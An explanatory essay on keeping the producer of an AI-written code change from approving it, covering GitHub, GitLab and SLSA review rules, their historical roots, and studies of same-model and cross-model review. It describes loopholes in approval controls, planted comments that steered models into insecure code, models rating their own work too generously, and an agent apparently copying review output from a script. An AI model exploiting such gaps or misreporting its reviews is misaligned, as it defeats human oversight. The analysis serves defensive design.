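# Independent review of AI-written code: keeping the producer of a change from approving it

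## Why the producer of a change should not approve it

In code review, someone reads a proposed change to a program before it becomes part of the program. Many software teams require this, and the service that stores their code blocks a change until a person other than its author has approved it. Review is partly a check on quality and partly a security control, because anyone who can change a program can change what it does to everyone who runs it. The practice developed when people wrote the code and other people reviewed it. AI systems now write many changes and review some of them, so it is no longer obvious who counts as "a person other than its author".

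### One change, from first edit to default branch

Suppose an online shop's checkout page rejects discount codes typed in lower case. The requester, a developer at the shop named Ruth, writes a short description of the fault and assigns it to an AI agent, a system that uses tools to write, test and submit code with some autonomy. The shop keeps its code on the hosting platform GitHub, and the agent is Copilot, which GitHub also runs.

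The shop's code sits in a repository, which holds the files and their history. A repository can contain several parallel versions of the files, called branches. The shop builds its releases from the default branch, usually named "main". According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, Copilot creates a separate branch and works in a temporary environment where it can explore the code, edit it and run tests. Here the agent changes the function that compares discount codes to ignore case, and adds a test. It then saves the work as a commit, which is a recorded edit to one or more files with a unique ID, a time and the name of whoever made it.

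That name is an identity, meaning an account or credential that the platform recognises as one actor. On GitHub, a personal account belongs to an individual, while a GitHub App is a program that an organisation installs and that acts under its own identity. The platform can compare identities but cannot directly determine which people are behind them.

Next the agent opens a pull request, which proposes the change for review (GitLab calls this a "merge request"). The pull request shows the lines that the change adds and removes. Anyone with read access can review it, and GitHub's *About pull request reviews* lists three outcomes: comment, approve, or request changes. Only an approval records a decision that the change may go in. Ruth's colleague Daniel reads the new lines, notices that a trailing space would still make a code fail, and requests a fix. The agent adds a second commit. Daniel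 approves, and Ruth merges the pull request, which adds its commits to the default branch. Customers receive them in the next release.

Daniel's decision binds Ruth only if the shop has configured the platform to enforce it. The platform allows changes to a protected branch only under stated conditions, and a required review is the condition that a change have a set number of valid approvals. Without a required review, a request for changes is "purely informational", according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, so Ruth could have merged over Daniel's objection.

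The underlying rule is that whoever produced a change may not supply its required approval. "Produced" has to cover everyone and everything that shaped the change, so in the example the producer is Ruth and the agent together. A review by either of them is self-review, which may be useful but cannot count as the approval required to merge the change into the default branch.

*Source*, part of the public security framework SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), contains a current version of this rule. At its highest level, two or more "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch before it goes in. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers of a change someone else uploaded. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an agent cannot be one. The agreement must also cover the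 final version of the change, because otherwise an author could get approval for harmless code and then add something else. If Daniel had approved the agent's first commit, he would have had to look again after the second.

### Catching mistakes and stopping unilateral changes

SLSA describes the benefit of its review requirement as "Improved code quality and resistance to insider threats." These two purposes require different things from the reviewer.

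To catch an author's mistakes, a reviewer has to make different ones. The chance that a fault survives review is the chance that the author introduces it, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer misses it given that the author introduced it. That condition matters because a reviewer who misses one fault in five overall might still miss nearly all the faults that come from a belief he shares with the author. His overall miss rate is then a poor guide to how well he protects against that author's characteristic errors.

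Review can stop one party from acting alone only if the reviewer is outside the producer's control. The reviewer's skill matters less here than whether the producer could secure approval alone, by writing the reviewer's instructions, repeating the review until it passes, using the reviewer's credentials, or turning off the review requirement.

A control can be good at catching mistakes and still fail completely to stop unilateral changes. Suppose Ruth sets up a second agent, built on another company's model, to review what the first one writes. It correctly reports that a fix will break on servers set to Turkish, where lower-casing "SPRING" produces a dotless "ı" and the result no longer matches "spring". A tired human might well have missed that. But Ruth wrote the second agent's instructions and holds its credentials. If she wanted to hide a discount code that gives her friends everything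 free, she could tell the reviewer to skip that file, or post the approval herself. The review improves the code but places no limit on Ruth. GitHub's treatment of its own AI reviewer, Copilot, fits this distinction. GitHub displays Copilot's approvals next to those of people with write access, but does not count them toward the required number.

The reverse failure looks more like a proper review. Daniel is a person with his own account, and Ruth has no authority over him. He reads every line and would certainly reject a hidden code for free shopping. But he and Ruth both wrongly believe that no two discount codes differ only in their capital letters. The marketing department once issued "Gift5K" and "gift5k" for different amounts. Daniel approves the change, and some customers receive the wrong discount. The approval requirement kept Ruth from merging the change alone, but Daniel missed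 the fault because he shared her mistaken belief.

If Daniel approves every change without reading it, the control serves neither purpose. The record still shows two people and satisfies a rule that counts approvals, but Ruth is in practice acting alone as long as she can rely on Daniel not to look.

### Where the rule comes from

The idea that one party should not be able to act alone is older than pull requests. In September 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial on how a computer with many users can stop them from reading or altering what they should not. One of its eight design principles is separation of privilege, which holds that, where feasible, a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than one that needs a single key.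 Saltzer and Schroeder credit Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the principle was relevant to computers. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and the system that fires a nuclear weapon only when two people both give the correct command.

Saltzer and Schroeder reason that once the mechanism is locked, its owner can separate the two keys and make "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals" responsible for them. From then on, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to defeat it. This benefit is lost if one person controls both keys, as Ruth does when she holds the reviewing agent's credentials. Saltzer and Schroeder also allow a program to hold a key, while SLSA requires humans. The two positions are closer than they look, because a program is a useful second keyholder only if the first keyholder cannot tell it what to do.

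The paper also gives the example of a user who wants a file to change only if two users agree, which is more or less a required review. It lists this among the controls that users would have to program for themselves. In 1975, only a few of the most advanced system designs had tried to make such programming possible.

Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguish protection from the prevention of mistakes. They write in a footnote that mechanisms that guard against accidents are often essential, but have little value as protection if a user can deliberately bypass them. Ruth's second agent has this weakness because it can be deliberately bypassed.

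The other source comes from accounting. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Military security at the time mainly controlled who could read documents at each classification level. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about integrity, which means preventing anyone from falsifying or corrupting records, and that the military model of ranked secrecy labels could not fully express this. They found two mechanisms central to commercial practice. The "well-formed transaction" lets users alter data only through programs that keep it consistent. Separation of duty divides an operation into parts and requires a different person for each.

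Clark and Wilson use a purchase to show why duties should be separated. Different employees authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise payment. If one employee could do all of this, he could order from a company that does not exist and pay it for goods that never arrive. When different people handle each step, the records should match the goods in the warehouse unless several people conspire. Clark and Wilson also apply this principle to software, where anyone allowed to create or certify a transaction program may not run it on live data. Required review similarly prevents the producer of a change from merging it without someone else's approval.

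The paper quickly prompted specialists to hold a workshop at Bentley College in Massachusetts in October 1987, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. The workshop aimed to define a model of information integrity.

Code review uses what security researchers call dynamic separation of duty, under which employees can switch between producing and approving work instead of holding one role permanently. A clerk may prepare payment vouchers on one occasion and issue cheques on another, but may never issue the cheque for a voucher he prepared himself. In the same way, two developers can review each other's changes but not their own. The computer therefore has to track the history of each item as well as the permissions of each user. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, gave a real commercial example of such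 a policy that the US government's standard security mechanisms of the period could not implement on their own. They also described a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that included separation of duty but did not satisfy Clark and Wilson's rules, so businesses could evidently make the separation work without adopting the whole formal model.

Saltzer and Schroeder drew their principles from experience and said that they serve best as warnings, not absolute rules. Clark and Wilson reasoned from what auditors already did. Neither paper measures how often a second person prevents a loss, and neither has much on how well that person checks the work. They make a good case for not letting one party act alone, but the case for review as a way of catching mistakes needs different evidence, about what particular reviewers find.

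### What AI agents change

Both papers assume that a system can tell who did what, but AI agents weaken that assumption. Saltzer and Schroeder call the holder of permissions a "principal" and treat it as the unit of accountability. The purchase in Clark and Wilson's example is safe only if the four names on the forms belong to four different people.

A person and a program now share authorship of a change. Ruth chose the problem and worded the request, and the model wrote the code. If Ruth asked for the wrong thing, the agent may have built it without error, and Ruth is badly placed to notice. She can check that the code does what she asked, but someone else should judge whether she asked for the right thing. The requester therefore counts as part of the producer even if she typed none of the code. A colleague may also take over the agent's branch and finish the work by hand. Copilot can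 also start on a schedule or when someone opens an issue (a report of a fault or a suggestion). Anyone may open an issue on a public repository, so a stranger's text may shape a change that no employee requested that day.

GitHub's records don't show an agent's role in a change consistently. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) collected 456,535 pull requests that five coding agents had produced on GitHub up to June 2025, and they had to identify different agents in different ways. Devin appeared as the author, under a bot account. For OpenAI's Codex they searched for a prefix in the branch name, and for Anthropic's Claude Code, a line in the text naming Claude as co-author. A rule that compares the author's account with the approver's account uses only the first of these clues.

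One person can also operate many identities. People could always open a second account to approve their own work, but that took deliberate deceit. A developer who uses several agents may now have several accounts for ordinary reasons. If an agent submits a change under its own identity and the developer directing it approves the change under hers, a platform that only compares accounts will count them as two independent parties. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, GitHub closes this gap for its own agent by not counting the requester's approval toward the required number. Clark and Wilson could treat conspiracy as the remaining risk because it is difficult for one employee to recruit another, who may refuse or report him. That difficulty does not arise when two agents take instructions from the same person.

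SLSA allows an organisation to let a "trusted robot" merge changes without two-party review, provided nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or codebase. Its examples are bots that move code between repositories and Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating the outside software that a project relies on. A bot that moves files does much the same thing whoever starts it. An AI agent's codebase may be just as well guarded, but what the agent writes depends on its prompt, which a single developer can write. Read literally, SLSA's condition might be met even if one person controls what the agent writes. To preserve the purpose of the exception, an organisation would also have to check who controls the agent's instructions.

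Finally, changes arrive faster than people can read them. Li and colleagues found one developer who submitted 164 pull requests through agents in three days, after submitting 176 without agents in three years. Reviewing the 164 at fifteen minutes each would have taken a colleague 41 hours.

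## Working out who produced an AI-written change

To stop Ruth from approving her own change, the shop has to know that the change is hers. GitHub stores the account that opened the pull request, the names on each commit and, for some agents, a log of the agent's session, but it has no single entry for the producer. These records can disagree, and GitHub's basic rule uses only the first, preventing the account that opened the pull request from approving it.

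The name on a commit is weak evidence of who wrote it, because it usually comes from settings on the developer's own machine. *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (2025) gives settings that make Anthropic's coding agent commit as "Claude Code" instead of under the developer's name, and similar settings could put any name there. Claude Code also adds a line naming Claude as co-author by default, but *You can disable AI attribution in Claude Code commits* (Velazquez, 2026) shows how to remove it. Li and colleagues relied on such a line to find Claude Code's pull requests, so a search like theirs misses the work of anyone who has turned it off. Researchers who study AI systems reviewing each other's code face the same difficulty.

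Copilot's commits are better evidence of who produced a change. GitHub lists Copilot as their author and the person who asked for the work as co-author. Each commit links to the session log and carries a signature, which shows that Copilot made the commit and that nobody has altered it since.

Working out who produced an AI-written change requires checking its history for who chose the task, who wrote or added to the agent's instructions, and who edited the code. None of them can give an independent approval, even if the platform shows a different account as the author.

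### An agent working under a developer's own account

Suppose Ruth runs Claude Code on her laptop and submits the resulting change herself. GitHub records only Ruth as the author, although she and the agent produced the change together. Her approval should not count, and GitHub correctly prevents her from giving one because it treats the agent's work as hers.

This can happen while Ruth is away from her desk. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes saved prompts that Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, on a schedule or in response to an event. Each routine belongs to one person, and its commits and pull requests carry that person's GitHub identity. It runs without permission prompts, so Ruth can be the recorded author of code she has never seen.

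Someone other than the person named on the pull request may also have shaped the change. Another program can start a routine by sending it a request with a secret token, and the request may include free text that the agent receives along with the saved prompt. If Daniel has the token for Ruth's routine, he can add "and let customers combine discount codes" to the task. The pull request opens in Ruth's name, so GitHub counts Daniel as an independent reviewer when he approves it. The token belongs to the routine, so it does not identify Daniel as the sender.

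Shared accounts cause a similar problem. If Ruth and Daniel both use an account called "shop-dev", GitHub treats them as one author. Ruth can then open a pull request from the shared account and approve it from her personal one. A team can create such an account without meaning to. For example, Devin is a coding agent that connects to GitHub as an outside service, and its instructions for signing commits suggest giving it a dedicated GitHub user account, with an address such as devin@company.com. GitHub treats this as an ordinary user account, so anyone who can log in to it has a second identity. SLSA requires the platform to document how it identifies actors and recommends tying their activity to authenticated identities, but a login cannot distinguish two people who share a password.

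### An agent with its own account

When Ruth assigns the discount-code bug to Copilot, Copilot opens the pull request under its own account. If the platform only stopped authors from approving their own pull requests, it would block Copilot's approval but allow Ruth's, even though she directed the work.

GitHub's requester rule closes this gap by not counting an approval from the person who asked Copilot to create the pull request. She can still approve it to record that she has read the code. If the shop requires one approval, Ruth's change still needs Daniel's approval.

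GitHub's pages differ on whether Ruth can submit an approval. Its page on risks says the rule "prevents" the requester from approving. The page on required reviews also says the requester cannot approve, but mentions only a person who assigned Copilot to an issue, as did GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* when the agent was in preview. GitHub's current page on reviewing Copilot's output says instead that the requester's approval does not count. Under either version, Ruth cannot meet the requirement alone. A team that wants her approval in the record for another purpose should test whether GitHub lets her submit it.

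An older version of the gap involved the reviewer's identity, since a developer could use an automated job to approve her own change. In January 2022, GitHub introduced a setting that controls whether GitHub Actions, its service for running automated jobs, can approve pull requests (GitHub, 2022). The same question now applies to Copilot's separate review feature, whose approval can count toward the required number if someone turns on an option described in GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026).

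GitLab treats the person who requests an AI-written change as its author. According to GitLab's *Composite identity*, its agents act with a credential that combines a service account, which belongs to a program, with the identity of the person who made the request. A developer guide, also titled *Composite Identity*, tells GitLab's programmers always to record that person as the merge request's author. By default, GitLab stops authors from approving their own merge requests, but if the service account were the author, the person directing it could approve its work.

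GitHub has since made the requester easier to see. A search for Ruth's pull requests now includes those that Copilot opened at her direction, and a new dashboard shows the author as the person "with Copilot", according to GitHub's *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches* (2026). Generated release notes also credit her for those pull requests, according to *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026). These announcements cover searches and credit, and the restriction on approval is a separate rule.

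### Whether the requester rule covers other companies' agents

The answer depends on how the agent reaches GitHub. Developers can assign work to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex from within GitHub, much as they do with Copilot. According to *About third-party coding agents*, GitHub applies "the same security protections, mitigations, and limitations" to them as to Copilot. GitHub lists the requester rule among Copilot's mitigations, so the rule should apply to these agents too, although the page on third-party agents does not mention it.

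A team that uses Claude or Codex has some reason to test the requester rule, because at least one GitHub protection reached those agents later than Copilot. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) announced in June that the automatic scan for vulnerabilities and leaked passwords was generally available for Claude and Codex, and the scan already covered Copilot's code. In a spare repository that requires one approval, one person can ask the agent for a trivial change, approve it from the same account, and see whether GitHub then allows the merge. That person should not be an administrator, because GitHub lets administrators merge without an approval.

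GitHub's assurance concerns agents that developers assign through GitHub itself. Devin connects through its own GitHub App, and the result depends on a setting called "Open PRs as". An administrator has three choices:

- "Devin" always opens the pull request under Devin's identity. GitHub's author rule then blocks only Devin, and unless GitHub also applies its requester rule here, Ruth's approval of work she requested will count.
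- "User" opens it as the person whose session it was, provided that person has linked a GitHub account. Otherwise it falls back to Devin.
- "User only" refuses to open it if the person has no linked account, although automations still fall back to Devin.

"User only" is the safest of these options for required review, although it makes the agent less visible. It makes Ruth the author, so the platform won't let her approve the change. Teams can still show Devin's name on the commits through a separate setting.

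Another option can undo this benefit by letting Devin open a pull request as anyone who contributed to the session, not just the person who started it. Suppose Ruth starts a session and writes most of the instructions, Daniel adds one remark, and the pull request opens as Daniel's. Ruth can then approve it, because the author rule blocks only Daniel. A team that relies on that rule should leave this option off.

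*GitHub has to change* (2026), an opinion piece by a developer, argues that GitHub needs a general way to distinguish humans from agents, which teams could use to build rules. That would help with agents that have their own accounts, but a rule would still need information about which human had directed which agent.

### An agent started by a schedule or by another agent

Nobody requests a scheduled change at the moment it starts, but someone set up the schedule. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* describes saved tasks that start Copilot hourly, daily or weekly, or when someone opens an issue or updates a pull request. GitHub attributes the resulting pull request to the person who created the automation and does not let that person approve it. If Ruth created a nightly automation that repairs failing tests, her approval of its changes should not count, even if she had forgotten about the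 automation.

Attribution is harder when the event that triggers an automation supplies part of the task. Suppose Daniel creates an automation that sends every new issue to Copilot, and months later Ruth opens an issue asking for a change to the refund page. GitHub attributes the pull request to Daniel, who wrote only a general instruction. Ruth chose and worded the task, but GitHub's rule allows her approval to count. Daniel's approval would in some ways be more useful, since he had no part in deciding what the refund page should do.

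Automations are not available in public repositories, and by default they ignore events from people without write access. These limits make it harder for a stranger to start an automation, but they do not help with Ruth, who has write access.

GitHub warns that one automation could also trigger another by opening an issue or pull request. If Ruth's automation opens an issue about slow searches and Daniel's automation sends it to Copilot, both developers have shaped the change, but both may be unaware of it until the pull request appears. Only the creator of an automation can see it in the list, which hides it even from repository administrators, but other people with access can see the sessions it starts, including the prompt and the log. To find the producer, a reviewer has to trace each of those sessions back to a person.

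Anthropic gives an example of such a chain across two repositories. When a developer merges a change to a software library, a routine ports the change to the library's version in another language and opens a matching pull request. SLSA requires a second review even though a reviewer has already approved the original change, because an approval applies to a particular repository and branch. The second pull request also contains new code.

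GitLab's composite identity normally includes the person who made the request, but scheduled automations run without a human user. So an organisation that uses them has to name someone responsible and make sure that person's approval does not count.

### A person who edits or steers an agent's draft

A colleague often takes over where an agent stops. Suppose Ruth asks Copilot for the discount-code fix and Copilot opens a pull request. Daniel then finds a bug in the fix, corrects it himself and adds a commit to the same pull request. He has now helped produce the change, so his approval would partly be self-review. Yet neither of GitHub's rules excludes him, because he did not open the pull request or ask Copilot to create it.

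By default, GitLab lets people who add commits to a merge request approve it, according to Spectral's *Ensure to prevent approvals by users who add commits*, a third-party security guide, but a project can turn on a setting that stops them.

Such a setting is also limited, because Daniel can change the code without writing a commit. Anyone with write access can mention Copilot in a comment and tell it what to do. If Daniel comments "also skip the limit on refunds for staff accounts", Copilot makes the commit. GitHub records Daniel as the commit's co-author, but its requester rule applies to the person who asked for the pull request. A rule about who pushed commits might not cover Daniel either.

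A reviewer can report a fault without becoming a producer of the change. Daniel did this when he pointed out that a trailing space would make a discount code fail but left the remedy open. If reporting a fault disqualified reviewers, they could never approve a change after finding a fault in it. A reasonable test is whether the reviewer decided what the code should do or how it should do it. Someone who gives the agent a specific design should let another person approve the result, especially when the design affects money or access.

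### Two trusted persons under SLSA

SLSA defines its review requirement in terms of people rather than accounts, which GitHub uses. Source Level 4 in version 1.2 requires two trusted persons, who can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. The second combination allows for a change uploaded by someone the organisation does not trust. Such a person can propose or review changes but not approve them.

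Three SLSA contributors explained the background to this requirement in a post on the draft. The SLSA community had put off two-party review after failing to agree on it. The three proposed it again because an updated threat analysis showed it to be the strongest control against many ways to tamper with source code. They placed it at the highest level because it can be very difficult for a project with a single maintainer to meet. An agent such as Copilot does not remove that difficulty, because it adds a second account but the project still has only one trusted person.

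How the requirement applies to Copilot depends on who counts as the uploader, a term that SLSA's list of roles does not define. If Copilot is the uploader, the change resembles one from an outsider, and two people must review it. Ruth can be one of them, because the two-reviewer combination does not exclude the person who asked for the change. If Ruth is the uploader, acting through Copilot, Daniel's review is enough.

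The cautious reading is better supported because SLSA requires both people to agree to the final version, and Ruth made her request before any version existed. She may have wanted a fix, but not this one. If she reads the finished code and approves or merges it, she has agreed to that version. A person who uses an agent on her own machine, reads what it wrote and submits it under her own name has done much the same, so it is reasonable to treat her as the uploader.

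### Whether an AI agent can be a "trusted robot"

SLSA allows trusted robots an exception from two-party review only if nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or codebase and the organisation has authorised it to act in "explicitly defined contexts". A comparable GitLab feature, *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies*, lets chosen service accounts bypass approval rules for jobs such as copying a repository or updating version numbers.

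Neither condition mentions prompts, so it is open to interpretation whether an agent that one developer steers can qualify. A literal reading would allow it, because Ruth's prompt is only an input, and ordinary robots have inputs too. For example, Dependabot proposes new versions of outside software, and the maintainer of that software decides what each version contains. SLSA evidently allows some influence over what a robot brings in.

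The case against giving Copilot the exception is stronger. Level 4 is for organisations that want assurance against "unilateral changes that would subvert their intent". With the exception, Ruth could describe the change she wanted and it would reach the default branch without anyone else agreeing. Her prompt would alter what Copilot does, just as editing an ordinary bot's code alters what that bot does. Dependabot has a narrow task, whereas a general coding agent may edit any file for any reason, which is hard to describe as an explicitly defined context. An agent steered by one developer's prompt should therefore not qualify, though this interpretation follows the rule's purpose and goes beyond its wording.

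An agent with a fixed, narrow task might qualify, but only if the organisation kept its prompt in a protected branch, required two people to approve any edit to the prompt, and restricted both the text the agent can read and the files it can alter. Copilot's automations do not currently meet the first condition, because GitHub stores their prompts outside the repository, where pull requests do not govern them. Even if an agent qualified, the exception would only let its own changes skip review. The agent still could not approve Ruth's changes, because it would not count as a trusted person.

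### Five changes by two developers and one agent

Suppose Ruth and Daniel are the shop's only developers, both are trusted persons, and Copilot is the only agent with an account. GitHub requires one approval, and Copilot's approvals do not count. The last column uses the cautious reading of SLSA, under which a person who only gave an agent a task is not the uploader.

| Change | Author on GitHub | Producer | Approval that counts on GitHub | Agreement needed under SLSA Level 4 |
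|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth runs an agent on her laptop, reads the code and submits it | Ruth | Ruth and the agent | Daniel's | Ruth as uploader, Daniel as reviewer |
| Ruth assigns an issue to Copilot | Copilot, at Ruth's request | Ruth and Copilot | Daniel's | Ruth and Daniel as reviewers |
| Ruth's nightly automation starts Copilot | Attributed to Ruth | Ruth and Copilot | Daniel's | Ruth and Daniel as reviewers |
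| Ruth assigns an issue to Copilot, and Daniel adds a commit | Copilot, at Ruth's request | Ruth, Daniel and Copilot | Daniel's | Ruth and Daniel as reviewers |
| Ruth opens an issue, and Daniel's automation sends it to Copilot | Attributed to Daniel | Ruth, Daniel and Copilot | Ruth's | Ruth and Daniel as reviewers |

When Ruth alone directs the agent, the approval that counts on GitHub comes from someone who did not help produce the change. When Daniel adds a commit or Ruth's issue starts Daniel's automation, it comes from someone who did. SLSA can still accept these last two changes once both developers have reviewed the final version, because two-party review is meant to ensure that neither acted alone. However, no one who was uninvolved in the change has checked it for mistakes that both developers share.

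Ruth and Daniel can avoid part of this without hiring anyone. If Copilot's pull request is safe to merge as it is, Daniel can approve it unchanged and put his correction in a separate pull request for Ruth to approve. Each change then has a reviewer who did not produce it. If Copilot's pull request is not safe to merge without the correction, they need a third person to review it.

GitHub's approval count cannot enforce the cautious reading of SLSA for a team this small. When Ruth assigns an issue to Copilot, her approval does not count, so requiring two approvals would block the change until a third developer approved it. The shop can instead keep the required number at one and have Ruth routinely merge the pull request herself after reading the version Daniel approved. GitHub would enforce Daniel's approval, but the shop would have to rely on Ruth to read the change and merge it herself.

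## Choosing the reviewer: what a second model adds

Once Ruth knows that she and her agent produced the discount-code fix, she has to decide who should check it. She can ask the agent to review the code in the session where it wrote it (same-session review). She can also show the change to the same model in a new session (fresh-context review), to a different model (cross-model review), or to Daniel.

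These reviewers differ in how much they share with the writer. A reviewer in the same session has the writer's training and its whole conversation, including any wrong assumption in it. A reviewer in a new session has the same training but not the conversation. A different model was trained separately, but may have learned from much of the same text. Daniel has neither the conversation nor the training, but as the "Gift5K" codes showed, he can share Ruth's mistaken beliefs about the shop.

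### Reviewing in the session that wrote the code

A model's judgement of its own code depends on where the code appears. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write changes for issues from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues with tests for each. The models then rated the changes for correctness on a ten-point scale, and the tests showed which changes worked. In one format, a model wrote the change and rated it in the same reply. In another, the change appeared in the model's earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating. For comparison, the user pasted the change into a new conversation.

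Khullar and colleagues used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the model's ratings separated passing changes from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing change has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the change in a new conversation, 0.92 when the change was in the model's earlier turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in one reply. The model thus misordered about 1 pair in 100 in a new conversation and 8 to 11 pairs in 100 when it rated its work in the same conversation. The bias raised the ratings of failing changes more than those of passing ones.

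The bias also affected approval decisions. In a separate test, Khullar and colleagues planted code comments that steered the models into writing insecure changes, then asked the models whether to approve them. In one setting, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve the insecure change.

When the change appeared in a new conversation, telling a model who wrote it had little effect. The model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. So Ruth would gain little by adding "someone else wrote this" to her request in the original session. She should instead move the change to a new session, which Khullar and colleagues describe as a relatively easy way to avoid the problem. Letting the model reason more did not reliably reduce the bias.

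A team could easily miss this bias when testing its own setup. The bias was much weaker, and often absent, when models rated code that another model had written, even if the prompt presented it as their own. A team that tests a same-session reviewer on a stored collection of other people's bugs may therefore get an excellent score that does not carry over to the agent's own work.

The experiment was simpler than Ruth's situation because each model wrote its change in a single reply, whereas a coding agent may edit files and run tests for an hour before anyone asks for a review. The newest models Khullar and colleagues tested date from 2025.

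### Starting a fresh session

Starting a new session removes the conversation, but the reviewer is still the model that made the mistake. This is a limited handicap, because a model can recognise faults that it did not avoid when writing. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers used a mathematical solver to prove that 89 programs were vulnerable, then asked the model that wrote each one to check it for security problems. The models flagged 70 of the 89. All the programs were vulnerable, so the experiment did not measure how often the models would raise false alarms about safe code.

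Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared same-session and fresh-context review and found little difference. The study used 30 texts written, according to Song's logs, by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. Song ran ten kinds of review on every text, three times each, for a total of 900 sessions.

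Song scored the reviews by F1, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of planted errors that a reviewer found) and precision (the share of its reports that matched a planted error). A reviewer can't score well by reporting everything, because its precision would fall. Fresh-context review averaged 28.6% and same-session review 27.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The fresh sessions found slightly fewer of the planted errors, but a larger share of their reports was correct.

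Even this small gap is hard to interpret. The same-session reviewers had seen the original request and the fresh ones had not, so the session was not the only difference between them. The records are also poor. Claude Code ran all 360 same-model reviews and copied the results into files without keeping the raw output. For one same-session run, Song found 92% of the reported faults word for word in the script that had created the files. Song excluded that run because nobody could confirm that it contained real reviews, and treats the other same-model records as unverified.

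A second check by the same session scored 21.7%, worse than fresh-context review, and was the only kind of review that differed significantly from it. If Ruth asks her agent "are you sure?", she should not treat its answer as a second review.

Song's result is compatible with the finding of Khullar and colleagues, because Song asked for a list of faults and they asked for a rating. In the session where it wrote the code, a model might search for faults about as well as it would in a fresh session, but still be too generous when judging whether the code is good enough. If so, a fresh session matters most when the reviewer gives a verdict, as in a required review.

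### Adding a different model

Song also gave the 30 texts to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 had the highest average F1, 32.3%, but this was not significantly better than the 28.6% for fresh-context review by Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0% with the original request and 27.0% without it, so a different but weaker model showed no advantage over a fresh session of Claude, the model that wrote the texts.

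On the ten pieces of code, fresh-context Claude scored 40.7%, higher than GPT-5.4, which scored 37.2% with the request and 29.8% without it. GPT-5.4's overall lead came from the tutorials. Song did not test these differences for significance, but they give no reason to expect that a different model will review code better on its own.

The case for a second model is stronger when it reviews alongside the first. In Song's first run, one fresh-context review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh-context reviews together found 64 (42.7%). The difference was significant (95% confidence interval: 7 to 22 points). The first run was lucky for Claude, whose three fresh-context runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors. But the mixed pair's advantage did not depend on that luck, since even the weakest mixed pair across the runs found 44.7% of the errors, slightly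 more than the best pair of fresh-context reviews.

However, GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. On its own it found 64 errors in the first run, as many as the two fresh-context Claude reviews combined. Song therefore compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 texts for which every session had worked. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, which was not a significant difference. An experiment would need reviewers of equal ability, or writers from several companies, to separate the two explanations.

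A reviewer's different training can also cause false alarms. Song used a keyword search and attributed 187 of the cross-model reviewers' 1,995 false alarms to the reviewer's own assumptions. In most of these, the reviewer reported that a feature or tool did not exist. If Ruth's agent uses a recent addition to a library, a reviewer that has never encountered it may also report that it does not exist.

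Two problems affect all of Song's scores. The texts and the descriptions of the errors were in Korean, but Claude wrote 20 of its 30 first-run fresh-context reviews in English. The scoring program matched keywords, so it may have scored those reviews too low. It also counted correct reports of errors that nobody had planted as false alarms.

### Whether it matters which model reviews which

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.5 as both writer and reviewer. Each model drafted solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, and its drafts were reviewed by either the same model or the other one. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run the code. It had to return a complete program, either the original or a corrected version, and hidden tests checked whether that program worked.

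| Writer | Reviewer | Programs that passed | Failing drafts repaired | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | None | 83 (71.6%) | | |
| Codex | Codex | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 |
| Codex | Claude | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 |
| Claude | None | 106 (91.4%) | | |
| Claude | Claude | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 |

Codex's pass rate rose by 18 points when Claude reviewed its drafts and by 13 when Codex reviewed them itself, so most of the improvement came from reviewing the drafts at all. When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it broke 13 that worked and repaired 3. In one case, it replaced a correct method for finding a running median with one that failed the tests.

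The simplest explanation is that Claude was better at these problems. A strong reviewer can find many faults in a weaker model's drafts, but a weak reviewer has few chances to improve strong drafts and many to damage them. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of which model wrote and which reviewed from this difference in ability. Even with Claude's review, Codex's drafts did slightly worse than Claude's unreviewed programs and cost about twice as much per problem. On these problems, a team with access to both models would have done better to let Claude write the code.

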